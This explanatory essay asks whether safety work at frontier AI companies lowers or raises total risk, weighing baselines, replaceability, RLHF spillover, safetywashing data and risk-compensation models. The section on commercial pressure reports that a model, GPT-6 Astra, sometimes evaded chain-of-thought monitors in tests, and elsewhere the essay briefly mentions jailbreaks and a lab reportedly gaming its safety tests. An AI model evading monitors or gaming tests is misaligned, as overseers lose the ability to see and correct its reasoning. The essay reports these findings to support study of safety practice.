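# Whether employees at AI companies can tell if their safety work is helping or backfiring

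## Safety jobs in companies that race to build AI

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, carry out research and hold a conversation. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Their competitors include Meta in the United States and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China.

The leading companies also employ people to make AI less dangerous. These employees worry most about very large harms, such as a terrorist using a model to make a biological weapon, a foreign state stealing a model, or a model acting against the people who built it. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motive for the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind.

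An employee who took the job for that reason needs to know whether the work lowers the danger, changes nothing or adds to it. That is hard to see from inside, partly because of how these companies make decisions and what they reward.

### What safety staff do

Safety work means work done inside an AI company to reduce serious harm from its AI. The careers charity 80,000 Hours judges in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) that the overwhelming majority of roles at these companies speed up the building of more powerful systems, either directly through research or indirectly through work such as marketing and fundraising. It thinks some research, policy and security roles can still reduce risk, even at a company that makes things more dangerous overall.

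Alignment researchers try to make models behave as their developers intend. One technique is to write down a set of principles, have an AI model grade answers against them, and train the model towards the answers with better grades. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about making better use of human feedback, the category that includes this technique, and 19 were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. They found none on how to control a model that may already be working against its developers. Their count leaves out unpublished work and stops in July 2024, so it is a rough and dated guide to where the effort went.

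Other staff test what models can do and what they tend to do. Much of this is red-teaming, in which a specialist plays the attacker, asks the model for help with something very harmful, and records how much help it gives.

Safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing a finished model. They include classifiers, smaller AI systems that read users' messages and the model's answers and step in when an exchange looks dangerous. Users keep finding jailbreaks, tricks that get a model past its limits, so someone has to keep retraining the classifiers to catch new ones. Anthropic's web page of changes to its safety policy still includes its October 2024 plans for this work (Anthropic, 2026). The plans also cover security against thieves, who would most want a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model itself. One planned security task is to plant fake weights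 on the company's systems so that intruders who access them reveal themselves.

Finally, risk policy staff write the company's own rules. In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its definition of the point at which a model becomes dangerously useful for inventing new chemical or biological weapons. Such a change can determine which models need extra protection.

### From training to release

The rules are in a company's safety framework, its published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. The companies wrote them voluntarily, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. A system card is a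 narrower document, the safety report that a company publishes with a new model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes some of the work that safety staff do. Anthropic released the model on 1 September 2026 and has since released version 5.2. The model first learned from a large body of text and other data, and further training then turned it into an assistant that follows the company's written statement of values. Because a model can learn bad habits from its training tasks, safety staff were already involved at this stage, reviewing the training material for signs of cheating and lying.

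Testers start with snapshots, which are copies of a model that engineers save during training. One version is "helpful-only", meaning it has no safeguards, because a model that refuses dangerous requests can look less capable than it is. For Mythos 5.1, specialists in biology and chemistry worked through weapons scenarios with a helpful-only version and scored its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2. Two of the chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. On two long automated virology tasks, it scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 on these tasks as notable.

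Anthropic then had to judge what these numbers meant. It decided to treat the model as able to give significant help to a person with basic technical training who wants to make a known weapon. It concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the scarce specialists needed to make a new one. Anthropic did most of the testing itself, but outsiders also took part. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested how far the model could automate AI research, and its findings agreed with Anthropic's assessment that this risk was low.

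The result was one model in two forms. The general public got Claude Fable 5.1, which had the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, Fable 5, while vetted organisations could get Mythos 5.1, which had looser safeguards.

The people who ran the tests do not make the final decisions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, staff experts draft a risk report, which covers all the company's models and comes out every three to six months, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what to develop or deploy based on it. Afterwards they inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision only when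 the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose risks anyway.

Other safety staff supply evidence and advice. They can also report breaches of the policy, anonymously if they choose, and at least 200 employees can read the unredacted risk report. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, an internal advisory group similarly made recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decided. The US government has recently gained a say as well. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in 2026 to a small group of trusted partners first, and wrote that it did so at the government's request.

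### The commercial pressure

Two days after Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, and the first to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability under its framework. In the safety staff's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the model before it. But Astra had also become better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, which staff read as part of their monitoring. In tests where staff told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all outside use in which the model operates tools, and released Astra. That may have been the right decision, but an employee who had found the problem would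 have seen the finding published and the model released on the same day.

Rivals' releases also affect what a company will promise. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in the first version of its framework to pause if it could not get adequate protections ready before reaching the next level of capability. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with narrower ones, some of which depend on what competitors do. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument, but any company in a race could make it. Anthropic concedes in the same policy that safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

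Investors are another source of pressure on AI companies. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, raising about $81 billion. OpenAI had not yet gone public, while Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, has been publicly traded for two decades. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains, obliges it to balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI. That duty still allows it to decide in shareholders' favour. Before Anthropic went public, Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* described a possible scenario in which OpenAI releases a more powerful chatbot and analysts mark Anthropic down as slow and too safe, even if the company believes it was right to wait.

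Anthropic's employees are also investors in the company. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports from the company's filing that staff held about 1.8 billion options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, on average $2.91, and about 1.1 billion other share awards. New shares sold for $83. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, puts the total at $232 billion, or roughly $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. Early hires raise that average considerably. Cameron cites an estimate that at most 2,800 employees held more than $10 million, so the typical holding was probably much closer to $10 million than to $44 million.

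These sums still tie employees' finances closely to the company's success. By Fore's averaging method, a one-dollar change in the share price changes an employee's wealth by more than half a million dollars. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and a further 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings, with the rest locked up for longer. 80,000 Hours noted in 2024 that pay at these companies often rewards people for staying, and that some stay longer than they think they should. A safety researcher who argues for delaying a model may be putting the value of their own and their colleagues' shares at risk, which could also affect how they read the evidence.

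### One employee's view

For a biologist on the testing team for a model like Mythos 5.1, the work has gone well by the ordinary standards of a job if the tests ran on time, the results were published in the system card, the managers were grateful, and nobody asked the team to soften a number.

But the model was released with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, so the tests may have changed nothing. If the biologist had turned the job down, another biologist might have produced the same scores. A thorough chapter on biology may have reassured customers and officials, and so helped the company sell a stronger model sooner. Or the tests may be the only reason the company kept those safeguards, when looser ones would have annoyed fewer paying users. The biologist's own experience fits all of these accounts equally well, even though the work made the world safer in some of them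 and less safe in at least one.

The founders of Anthropic faced a version of this at OpenAI. In late 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with several colleagues, partly over disagreements about safety and the company's direction, and they set up Anthropic in 2021. The effect of that decision is disputed. Anthropic published its safety framework in 2023, and 80,000 Hours thinks it influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create theirs. The departures also created a rival that now releases models in the same week as OpenAI. Safety staff at several companies have since resigned, some in 2026.

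*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a study that the US State Department commissioned from a company called Gladstone AI. Gladstone's researchers spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One employee said their lab was lax about safety because it did not want to slow its work. Another feared that their lab could not contain the highly capable system it expected to build soon. A person with direct knowledge of one lab's practices judged that the lab was gaming its safety tests.

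Gladstone did not name the employees or their companies. Their remarks don't show how common such fears were, because worried employees had more reason to talk than contented ones. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told Perrigo that many of them were weighing whether to go public, knowing that they would probably lose their influence over later decisions if they did. They could not weigh that loss properly without knowing how much influence they had.

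## What it means for safety work to help or to backfire

The biologist on the testing team could do every test well and leave the world no safer. To find out, one would have to compare the world with the tests in it to the world as it would have gone otherwise. That alternative course of events is the baseline, and the effect of the work is the difference between two risks:

*effect of the work = total risk with the work − total risk on the baseline*

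Safety work helps if it makes total risk lower than it would otherwise have been, and backfires if it makes total risk higher, whatever the work was for. Total risk is the chance that anyone's AI causes a catastrophe over a stated period, such as the next ten years, so it includes harm from rivals' models as well as the employer's. If the work makes a biological attack less likely but makes a model more likely to act against its developers, someone also has to judge how bad each would be.

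The formula can't be applied until someone names the baseline. The statistician Paul Holland argues in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) that any cause has an effect only relative to another cause. A drug can help patients compared with no treatment but harm them compared with the drug doctors already prescribe. Likewise, the claim that a safety team reduces risk is incomplete without a baseline.

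### Four baselines

On the vacancy baseline, the employee's post stays empty. On the replacement baseline, the company hires the next-best candidate. On the no-team baseline, the company trains and sells its models without any safety staff. On the no-company baseline, the company never existed, so its staff, investors and customers went elsewhere.

The no-team baseline is useful to a chief executive deciding whether to fund safety work at all, but it is a poor way to estimate any one person's effect. The first few researchers probably catch the worst problems, so a team can lower risk a great deal even if its fiftieth member adds almost nothing.

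People use the no-company baseline whenever they argue about whether Anthropic should exist. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* explains Joe Carlsmith's move in November 2025 from a charitable funder to the company. Carlsmith feels worse about an imagined AI landscape without Anthropic than about the real one, but adds that the comparison requires imagining what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. The world without Anthropic looks better if they would have made OpenAI more careful, but worse if they would have built similar models there with fewer checks.

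By contrast, the AI critic Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, expects technical safety researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind to do harm on balance. A critic in the online discussion of Ellen's essay would "feel better about a world where none of these would exist" but is "quite uncertain". Carlsmith is also less sure than they would like to be, and both are guessing how years of history would otherwise have gone.

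A company will still exist if an applicant turns down a job there, so the baseline for that decision is the job staying vacant, someone else taking it, or some mixture of the two.

### One job with two signs

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company's own systems have a 10.00% chance of causing a catastrophe if a safety post stays vacant. With the likely replacement in the post, the chance is 9.92%. With the applicant, who is slightly better, it is 9.90%.

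The research also has spillover, meaning gains in models' abilities or commercial value that come from safety research. Rival companies pick up these gains, which adds 0.15 percentage points to the risk elsewhere, regardless of who holds the post. All other risk is the same in every case, so the table leaves it out and adds the two figures.

| Who holds the post | Risk from the company's systems | Added risk elsewhere | Sum |
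|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| The likely replacement | 9.92 | 0.15 | 10.07 |
| The applicant | 9.90 | 0.15 | 10.05 |

The applicant raises total risk by 0.05 points compared with a vacancy but lowers it by 0.02 points compared with the replacement. The same research therefore backfires by the first comparison and helps by the second.

The sign changes because the replacement would have caused the same spillover, so it cancels out. This assumes that spillover is the same whoever holds the post. A more able researcher might well produce more of everything, including results that rivals can use. If the applicant's spillover were 0.18 points instead of 0.15, the sum would be 10.08, and hiring the applicant would also be worse than hiring the replacement.

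Usually nobody knows whether the post would have stayed empty. If *p* is the probability that it would have, the applicant's expected effect is 0.05*p* − 0.02(1 − *p*), or 0.07*p* − 0.02. This is zero when *p* is two sevenths, or about 29%. If *p* is higher than that, the applicant should expect to do harm by taking the job.

The applicant can also overstate their effect by accident if they measure the benefit and the harm against different baselines. They could count the full drop in the company's risk from 10.00% to 9.90%, which assumes the job would otherwise stay vacant, and then dismiss the spillover because somebody else in the job would have caused it anyway. No single baseline gives the resulting net gain of 0.10 points.

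### The replaceability argument

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same job with the same results. The philosopher William MacAskill gives the standard argument in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). A charity worker, Sophie, saves ten lives a week. Charity jobs are competitive, so if Sophie had turned hers down, the charity would have hired someone else, who might have saved nine. In that case, Sophie's taking the job saves one additional life a week.

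MacAskill used this to argue that many graduates would do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of their pay, since whoever else took that job would probably donate little. The argument also applies to harm. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, she adds to carbon emissions only if she causes more than the person who would otherwise have had the job. She may even lower them, because she cares about the climate and the typical engineer in that job does not.

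People use the same reasoning about AI companies. One commenter replied to Ellen, "If you don't take that job, someone less qualified will", and added that the replacement would also care less about safety. The commenter therefore thought that even jobs that advance AI's abilities were probably worth taking. If the argument is right, the replacement baseline is correct and the applicant in the example does good. But there are several reasons to doubt that it is entirely right.

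One is that some companies have no fixed number of jobs to fill. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, observes that firms such as the trading firm Jane Street hire everyone who is good enough, so a person who joins adds to the workforce without taking anyone's place. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied under Kuhn's post that the standard for "good enough" probably rises slowly as more people enter the field and falls as they leave, which offsets part of each new worker's contribution.

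According to 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability*, one more person entering a line of work creates somewhere between zero and one extra jobs in it. In the textbook model, the number is *d* / (*d* + *s*), where *d* measures how strongly employers' hiring responds to a change in wages and *s* measures how strongly workers' willingness to do the job responds. If the two are equal, one more entrant creates half a job. The result is close to zero where the number of places is fixed, as with medical training in Britain, and close to one in highly specialised work, where employers struggle to find anybody suitable.

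If hiring the applicant in the example adds half a job, expected risk rises by 0.015 points. Safety research at a frontier AI company is specialised, and a company like Anthropic, which recently listed on the stock market, is unlikely to be short of money for salaries. Both facts suggest that the applicant adds more than half a job. But managers may cap the size of a safety team however many good people apply, in which case the number could be much lower.

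The replacement may also be much worse than the applicant. According to 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds* (2019), this depends on how ability is spread among applicants. An employer loses little by missing the best applicant if many others are about equally good, but loses a lot if one or two are far better than the rest, even when hundreds have applied.

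A worker's impact also depends on where the displaced candidate goes. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, criticises the simple comparison between a worker and their replacement because it ignores the chain of replacements that follows. In an example from *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a software developer takes a job at one charity, which frees the next-best developer to work at a second charity. This in turn frees a third developer to replace someone not fully qualified at a third charity. The first developer may be barely better than the second and still improve all three organisations.

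In AI the chain can also spread harm. Suppose the displaced candidate in the invented example goes to another AI company and fills an identical post that would have stayed empty. That adds 0.07 points of risk, the difference between 10.07 and 10.00. The applicant's total effect is then −0.02 + 0.07, or +0.05, the same as on the vacancy baseline. If the displaced candidate instead took a government job and lowered risk by 0.05 points with work that nobody else would have done, the applicant's total effect would be −0.07. So where the displaced candidate works next can matter more than the applicant's own work.

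MacAskill concedes in a footnote that replacement can be "considerably more complex" than the ten-lives example. He leaves the complications aside because they do not affect the philosophical point, but they do affect what an applicant should do.

Ellen also objects to treating the choice as one person's decision. Ellen argues that if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending these jobs, a whole community would become aware that it may need to restrict the work. If the likely replacements then turned the jobs down too, the replacement baseline would no longer describe what happens. An organisation that advises thousands of people therefore has good reason to use a different baseline from the one a single applicant would use. This doesn't show that the jobs are harmful, and 80,000 Hours replied that the jobs can be the best step for some of its readers.

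80,000 Hours once promoted the replaceability argument. *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) apologised for sometimes having presented a misleadingly simple version of it, including as a partial defence of harmful jobs. In the revised view, the argument shows only that a person's true effect is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller. If a job appears to do a large harm, the true harm could be half that and still be large. The argument also faces a moral objection, since many people think it wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman was about to do it anyway.

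### The model, the company and the field

Whether safety work helps or backfires can also depend on whether one looks at a single model, a company, or the whole field. The model level covers how dangerous one AI system is, and the company level covers the risk from everything the company builds and does. The field level also includes every other developer. The definition of helping and backfiring applies at the field level, because people outside the industry have no reason to care whose model harms them.

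In the invented example, the applicant lowers the company's risk by 0.10 points compared with a vacancy but raises risk across the field. Safety work can also have opposite effects on a model and on the company. A filter that blocks questions about weapons makes a model safer, but the company as a whole may become more dangerous if it then releases a model it would otherwise have held back.

*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* describes a larger version of the problem ("p doom" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe). Suppose researchers show that models need another round of safety checks, which no law requires. Cautious companies adopt the checks and slow down. Reckless companies ignore them, pull ahead, attract more investment and use their stronger models to build the next ones faster. A reckless company is then in the lead, even though the cautious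 companies' models are safer than before.

The essay describes the claim that caution slows a company down as perhaps its weakest premise. It also acknowledges that the leading companies had similar capabilities despite their differences on safety. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 within two days of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra testing has already made careful companies lose the race. The argument also assumes weak regulation, but some lawmakers have already built on the companies' voluntary frameworks, and a rule that binds every company puts careful ones at less of a disadvantage. Safety work could backfire in this way, but there is little sign so far that the harm outweighs the good the research does.

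Founding Anthropic could only add to the risk of a catastrophe caused by Anthropic itself, because a company that does not exist cannot cause one. Carlsmith thinks the company has a serious chance of causing or helping to cause human extinction, but also expects it to lower risk across the field on balance, because a leading company is unusually well placed to share safety research, study alarming behaviour in its own models and support regulation. Carlsmith is wary of counting on such actions when they would significantly hurt the company's commercial success.

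An employee's effect on safety can also be the opposite of the company's. Carlsmith starts by assuming that an employee strengthens whatever the employer is already doing, so a job at a harmful company is probably harmful, but the good done by particular work can outweigh that. Carlsmith believes that some safety researchers do good at companies much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and so does not treat whether Anthropic is harmful overall as decisive in choosing whether to work there. A company that makes the world safer can also employ someone whose work makes it less safe.

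### Output, intentions and being listened to

Employees mostly see their output, such as papers, tests and safeguards. Impact is the change in risk that the output causes, and some output has none. For example, perhaps only some of the 80 safety papers that Delaney and colleagues sorted changed how companies train their models.

MacAskill gives the extreme example of Oskar Schindler, who ran factories that supplied the German army in the Second World War and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have, and their low output was part of the good he did. Conversely, an AI safety team could achieve excellent results that make a dangerous product easier to sell.

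Good intentions don't guarantee that safety work helps. They matter only if they change what a researcher does, for example by making the researcher more careful than a replacement would be. Carlsmith credits Anthropic's leaders and staff with good intentions and warns of extinction in the same sentence.

Influence here means that a decision came out differently because of the employee. Managers can listen to an employee without changing what they do. For the influence to help, the new decision also has to be better. A researcher who persuades a company to delay a model for a month has had influence, but total risk may have gone up if a less careful rival uses that month to take the company's customers.

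### Why nobody observes the baseline

An employee who takes the job never sees what would have happened if they had not. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. If a child spends a year on a new arithmetic course and then takes a test, for example, nobody can ever learn what the same child would have scored after a year on the old course. More access to the company's secrets would not remove this limit on what people can observe.

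Holland allows that causes can still be known. Scientists often deal with this problem by assuming that two cases are alike in every way that matters. The assumption works well for AI models because engineers can copy them exactly. A safety team can add a new safeguard to one of two identical copies, give both the same dangerous requests, and compare the answers. An employee can then come close to seeing how the model itself behaves with and without the safeguard, though the result may not hold for other requests.

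Applicants can also find out some facts about hiring. 80,000 Hours suggests asking the employer what it would do if it could not hire the applicant. A recruiter may know how long the post has been open and how close the next-best candidate came, but one who wants to fill the post has a reason to make the applicant feel indispensable. Later, the applicant can sometimes find out where the other candidate went and what they worked on.

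An employee's effect on company decisions is harder to judge. Comparing the company's decisions before and after the employee arrived works only if nothing else important changed. In Holland's example, someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on has good reason to think the switch did it, unless the light had already been going on and off by itself. In 2026 alone, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and went public. An employee who joined in January and saw a more cautious release in September could not easily tell how much of the change they had caused.

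When two cases are not alike, statisticians compare averages over large groups, ideally with treatments assigned at random. But there are only a handful of frontier AI companies, and researchers do not join them at random. The catastrophe the work is meant to prevent has not happened, so there are no outcomes to count. Even a reliable average for safety researchers could be wrong about any one of them.

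Spillover is among the hardest parts of the sum to estimate. An employee can see that a rival has adopted a technique, but not when the rival would have found it on its own or how much risk the earlier adoption added. In the invented example, the size of the spillover determines whether the choice of baseline changes the answer. If the spillover is 0.05 points instead of 0.15, the applicant lowers total risk by 0.05 points compared with a vacancy and by 0.02 compared with the replacement, so the job is worth doing on either baseline.

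## How safety work can add to the danger

In the invented example, safety research did harm only through spillover, but safety work can raise total risk in other ways. Safeguards can encourage a company to move faster, safety staff can lead people to trust the company more than they should, and a company that believes it is the safest can conclude that it has to stay ahead.

### Human feedback and the chatbot boom

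Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a much-discussed example of spillover. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and engineers train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) defends developing the technique at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020.

Christiano worked on the method to advance alignment. He expected simple versions to fail eventually, because people cannot always tell whether an answer is good and because a model might behave well only until it can get away with misbehaving. But most researchers at the time thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they took little interest in these deeper problems. Christiano wanted to get the basic method working so that people would start fixing its flaws.

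It worked better than expected. Dario Amodei, then Christiano's manager and now head of Anthropic, argued for using real people's ratings from the start. A larger team finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019. Christiano later led that team, which refined the method until it seemed ready for products, and some members began building it into products. OpenAI then used RLHF to train ChatGPT. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch.

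People dispute how much of that success came from RLHF. In the comments on Christiano's essay, one critic called RLHF roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. The critic thought ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano replied that ChatGPT was much easier to use than earlier models, and that people had not noticed how good those models already were. On this view, a chatbot trained on well-written sample conversations instead of with RLHF would have drawn about as much attention.

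Each side had some evidence. OpenAI had released one model trained on highly rated examples and a successor trained with RLHF, and Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. Another commenter had tried the older model and found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation. The two models may also have learned from different data, which would make the comparison less reliable. The critic later pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's aggressive early Bing chatbot, as an example of what companies could build without RLHF, and judged it "economically unviable". But nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney, and the critic was relying on another forum member's guess.

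The two sides disagreed less about the size of the effect than it first appeared. The critic put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano could accept that figure, and guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released. The critic thought the extra money did more harm than that suggests, because more of it went directly into building general AI. Christiano's "wild" guess was that all of his own work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

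Whether losing a few days matters depends on what people would have done with them. Christiano argues that losing a week in 2018 did little harm, because few people were then working to reduce the risk. He expects most of the useful safety work to happen once researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous. Holding RLHF back might also have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then rush to catch up. One commenter objected that it would be better not to rush then either.

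The argument also depends on what would have happened without Christiano's work. Christiano thinks RLHF would probably have been developed anyway, since the team that built ChatGPT would "pretty obviously" have done this or something equally good. The critic answered that the head of that team, John Schulman, also cared about safety, and would probably have dropped RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI. If so, the right comparison is with a world in which the whole group of safety-minded researchers did something else. Another commenter thought that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had no net effect. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or differently, matters a great deal. That is true, but it applies to the commercial harm as well as to the safety benefit.

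Alignment research can help create a hugely successful product, as RLHF did. We can't conclude from this that the research raised total risk, because nobody has measured its benefit. Christiano argues more generally that spillover should usually be small, because safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. That is a reasonable starting assumption, except when safety researchers happen to be working on the problem that keeps a product from selling.

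### Safety tests that measure ability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how far safety and ability overlap. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in ability as gains in safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. From these they calculated one ability score per model, using the single dimension along which the models differed most, which captured about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' ability rankings with their rankings on various safety tests. On every safety test, a higher score is meant to indicate a safer model. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

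| What the test is meant to measure | Test | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answering science questions too hard for most human supervisors to check | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
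| Not just telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP, biosecurity part | −87.5% |

Ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four safety tests are hard to tell apart from ability tests. Ren and colleagues put around half of the safety tests they examined in this group. A company can raise its scores on such tests just by training a larger model. The last two rows suggest that larger models of that period flattered users more and knew more about weapons.

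These correlations don't prove that safety research makes models more capable. They come from comparing different models, whereas a researcher can compare one model's scores before and after applying a technique. Ren and colleagues accept that this helps, but reply that norms like this tend to break down once a test becomes popular and companies want a high score. The models they studied are also old now, with Llama-3 and Mixtral among the strongest, so today's correlations may differ.

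*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes a related argument but doesn't update the numbers. AUC is a common measure of how well a system sorts one kind of case from another. The paper warns that people easily mistake better performance for better safety. A system that recognises objects more reliably makes fewer mistakes, but it also makes surveillance more effective.

This and the history of RLHF suggest that spillover varies greatly between kinds of safety work. It is probably largest for research that makes answers more accurate or pleasing, since customers pay for both, and smaller for research on resisting jailbreaks. By Delaney and colleagues' count, much of the companies' published safety research was of the first kind.

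### Safeguards that encourage speed

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safeguard has made each step safer. The usual example is a driver who puts on a seat belt and then drives faster.

GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* starts with a hypothetical puzzle. Researchers find a cheap way to align most AI systems and tell every company about it, yet the systems that companies deploy a few years later are just as dangerous as before.

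Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and three co-authors modeled one way safety work can add to the danger, which Modeling Cooperation explains in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. In the model, a company at any given time has to trade safety against performance. A safety breakthrough lets it build a safer system with the same performance. But the company can instead build a more powerful system at the old level of risk, and competition pushes it to do so, which can cancel out the whole safety gain.

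A simpler model with one company and invented numbers shows the arithmetic. The company chooses its speed of development, *x*, to maximise

*ax* − *kx*²/2 − *Lhx*

Here *a* is the gain from each unit of speed and *k* sets how quickly costs rise as the company goes faster. The hazard per unit of speed is *h*, and *L* is what the company itself would lose in a catastrophe. Its best speed is *x* = (*a* − *Lh*)/*k*, and total risk is *hx*. Safety work lowers *h*. With *a* = 10, *L* = 100 and *k* = 1, the results are:

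| Hazard per unit of speed | Speed the company chooses | Total risk | Total risk if speed is capped at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.06 | 4 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 8 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Safety work cuts the hazard per unit of speed from 0.08 to 0.06, but the company then doubles its speed from 2 to 4, so total risk rises by half. Safety researchers would have to get the hazard below 0.02 to bring total risk below its starting level. If a law held speed at 2, any cut in the hazard would lower total risk.

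In this model, a small safety improvement backfires only if the company is moving at less than half the speed it would choose if there were no danger. Here it starts at 2 and would choose 10 without danger. If the company cared only half as much about a catastrophe, so that *L* were 50, it would start at a speed of 6, and the same cut in hazard would take it to 7. Total risk would fall from 0.48 to 0.42. The less careful company is more dangerous both before and after the cut, but safety work does more good there because the company has less caution to give up. Modeling Cooperation similarly concludes from the fuller model that safety improvements may be most useful at companies that already push performance as far as they practically can.

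Safety work probably backfires less easily than it does in the simple model. In the model by Trager and colleagues, a safety improvement can raise total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers this "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, takes the possibility more seriously and shows that safety work can backfire even without a rival. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is *e*^(−*C*/*S*), where *C* is how capable an AI system the company deploys and *S* is the amount of safety work. If there is no catastrophe, the company gets *C* + *v*, where *v* is the value it places on life without the AI. Its best choice is *C* = *S* − *v*. If *v* is zero, the chance of survival stays at about 37% however much safety work is done, because the company deploys a proportionally more capable system. If *v*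 is positive, more safety work lowers the chance of survival, from 61% when *S* is twice *v* to 47% when *S* is four times *v*.

Trammell uses aviation as an example of how safety work can add to danger. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes. Early safety improvements therefore led to more accidents by getting people to fly. Later improvements made flying much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

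The evidence from other fields is mixed. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman found that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, but many later studies found little or no such effect. The evidence is stronger for NASCAR racing, where going slightly faster can win the race. An AI company in close competition is more like a racing driver than a commuter, though nobody has measured the effect in AI companies. Trammell guesses that riskier behavior usually cancels only part of a safety gain.

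In a recent economic model, AI companies respond to better safety research by racing faster, which cancels part of the benefit. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three identical companies racing to build AI that is better than any human scientist. Each gains from arriving early but counts only its own share of the danger. Gan borrows a 75% chance of catastrophe from a published scenario, so the numbers are illustrations and not forecasts. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% if no company sped up, but it falls only to 66% because they do. Over the range of improvements Gan tested, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. Safety research still helps in this model, but less than a researcher would expect from looking at one AI system alone.

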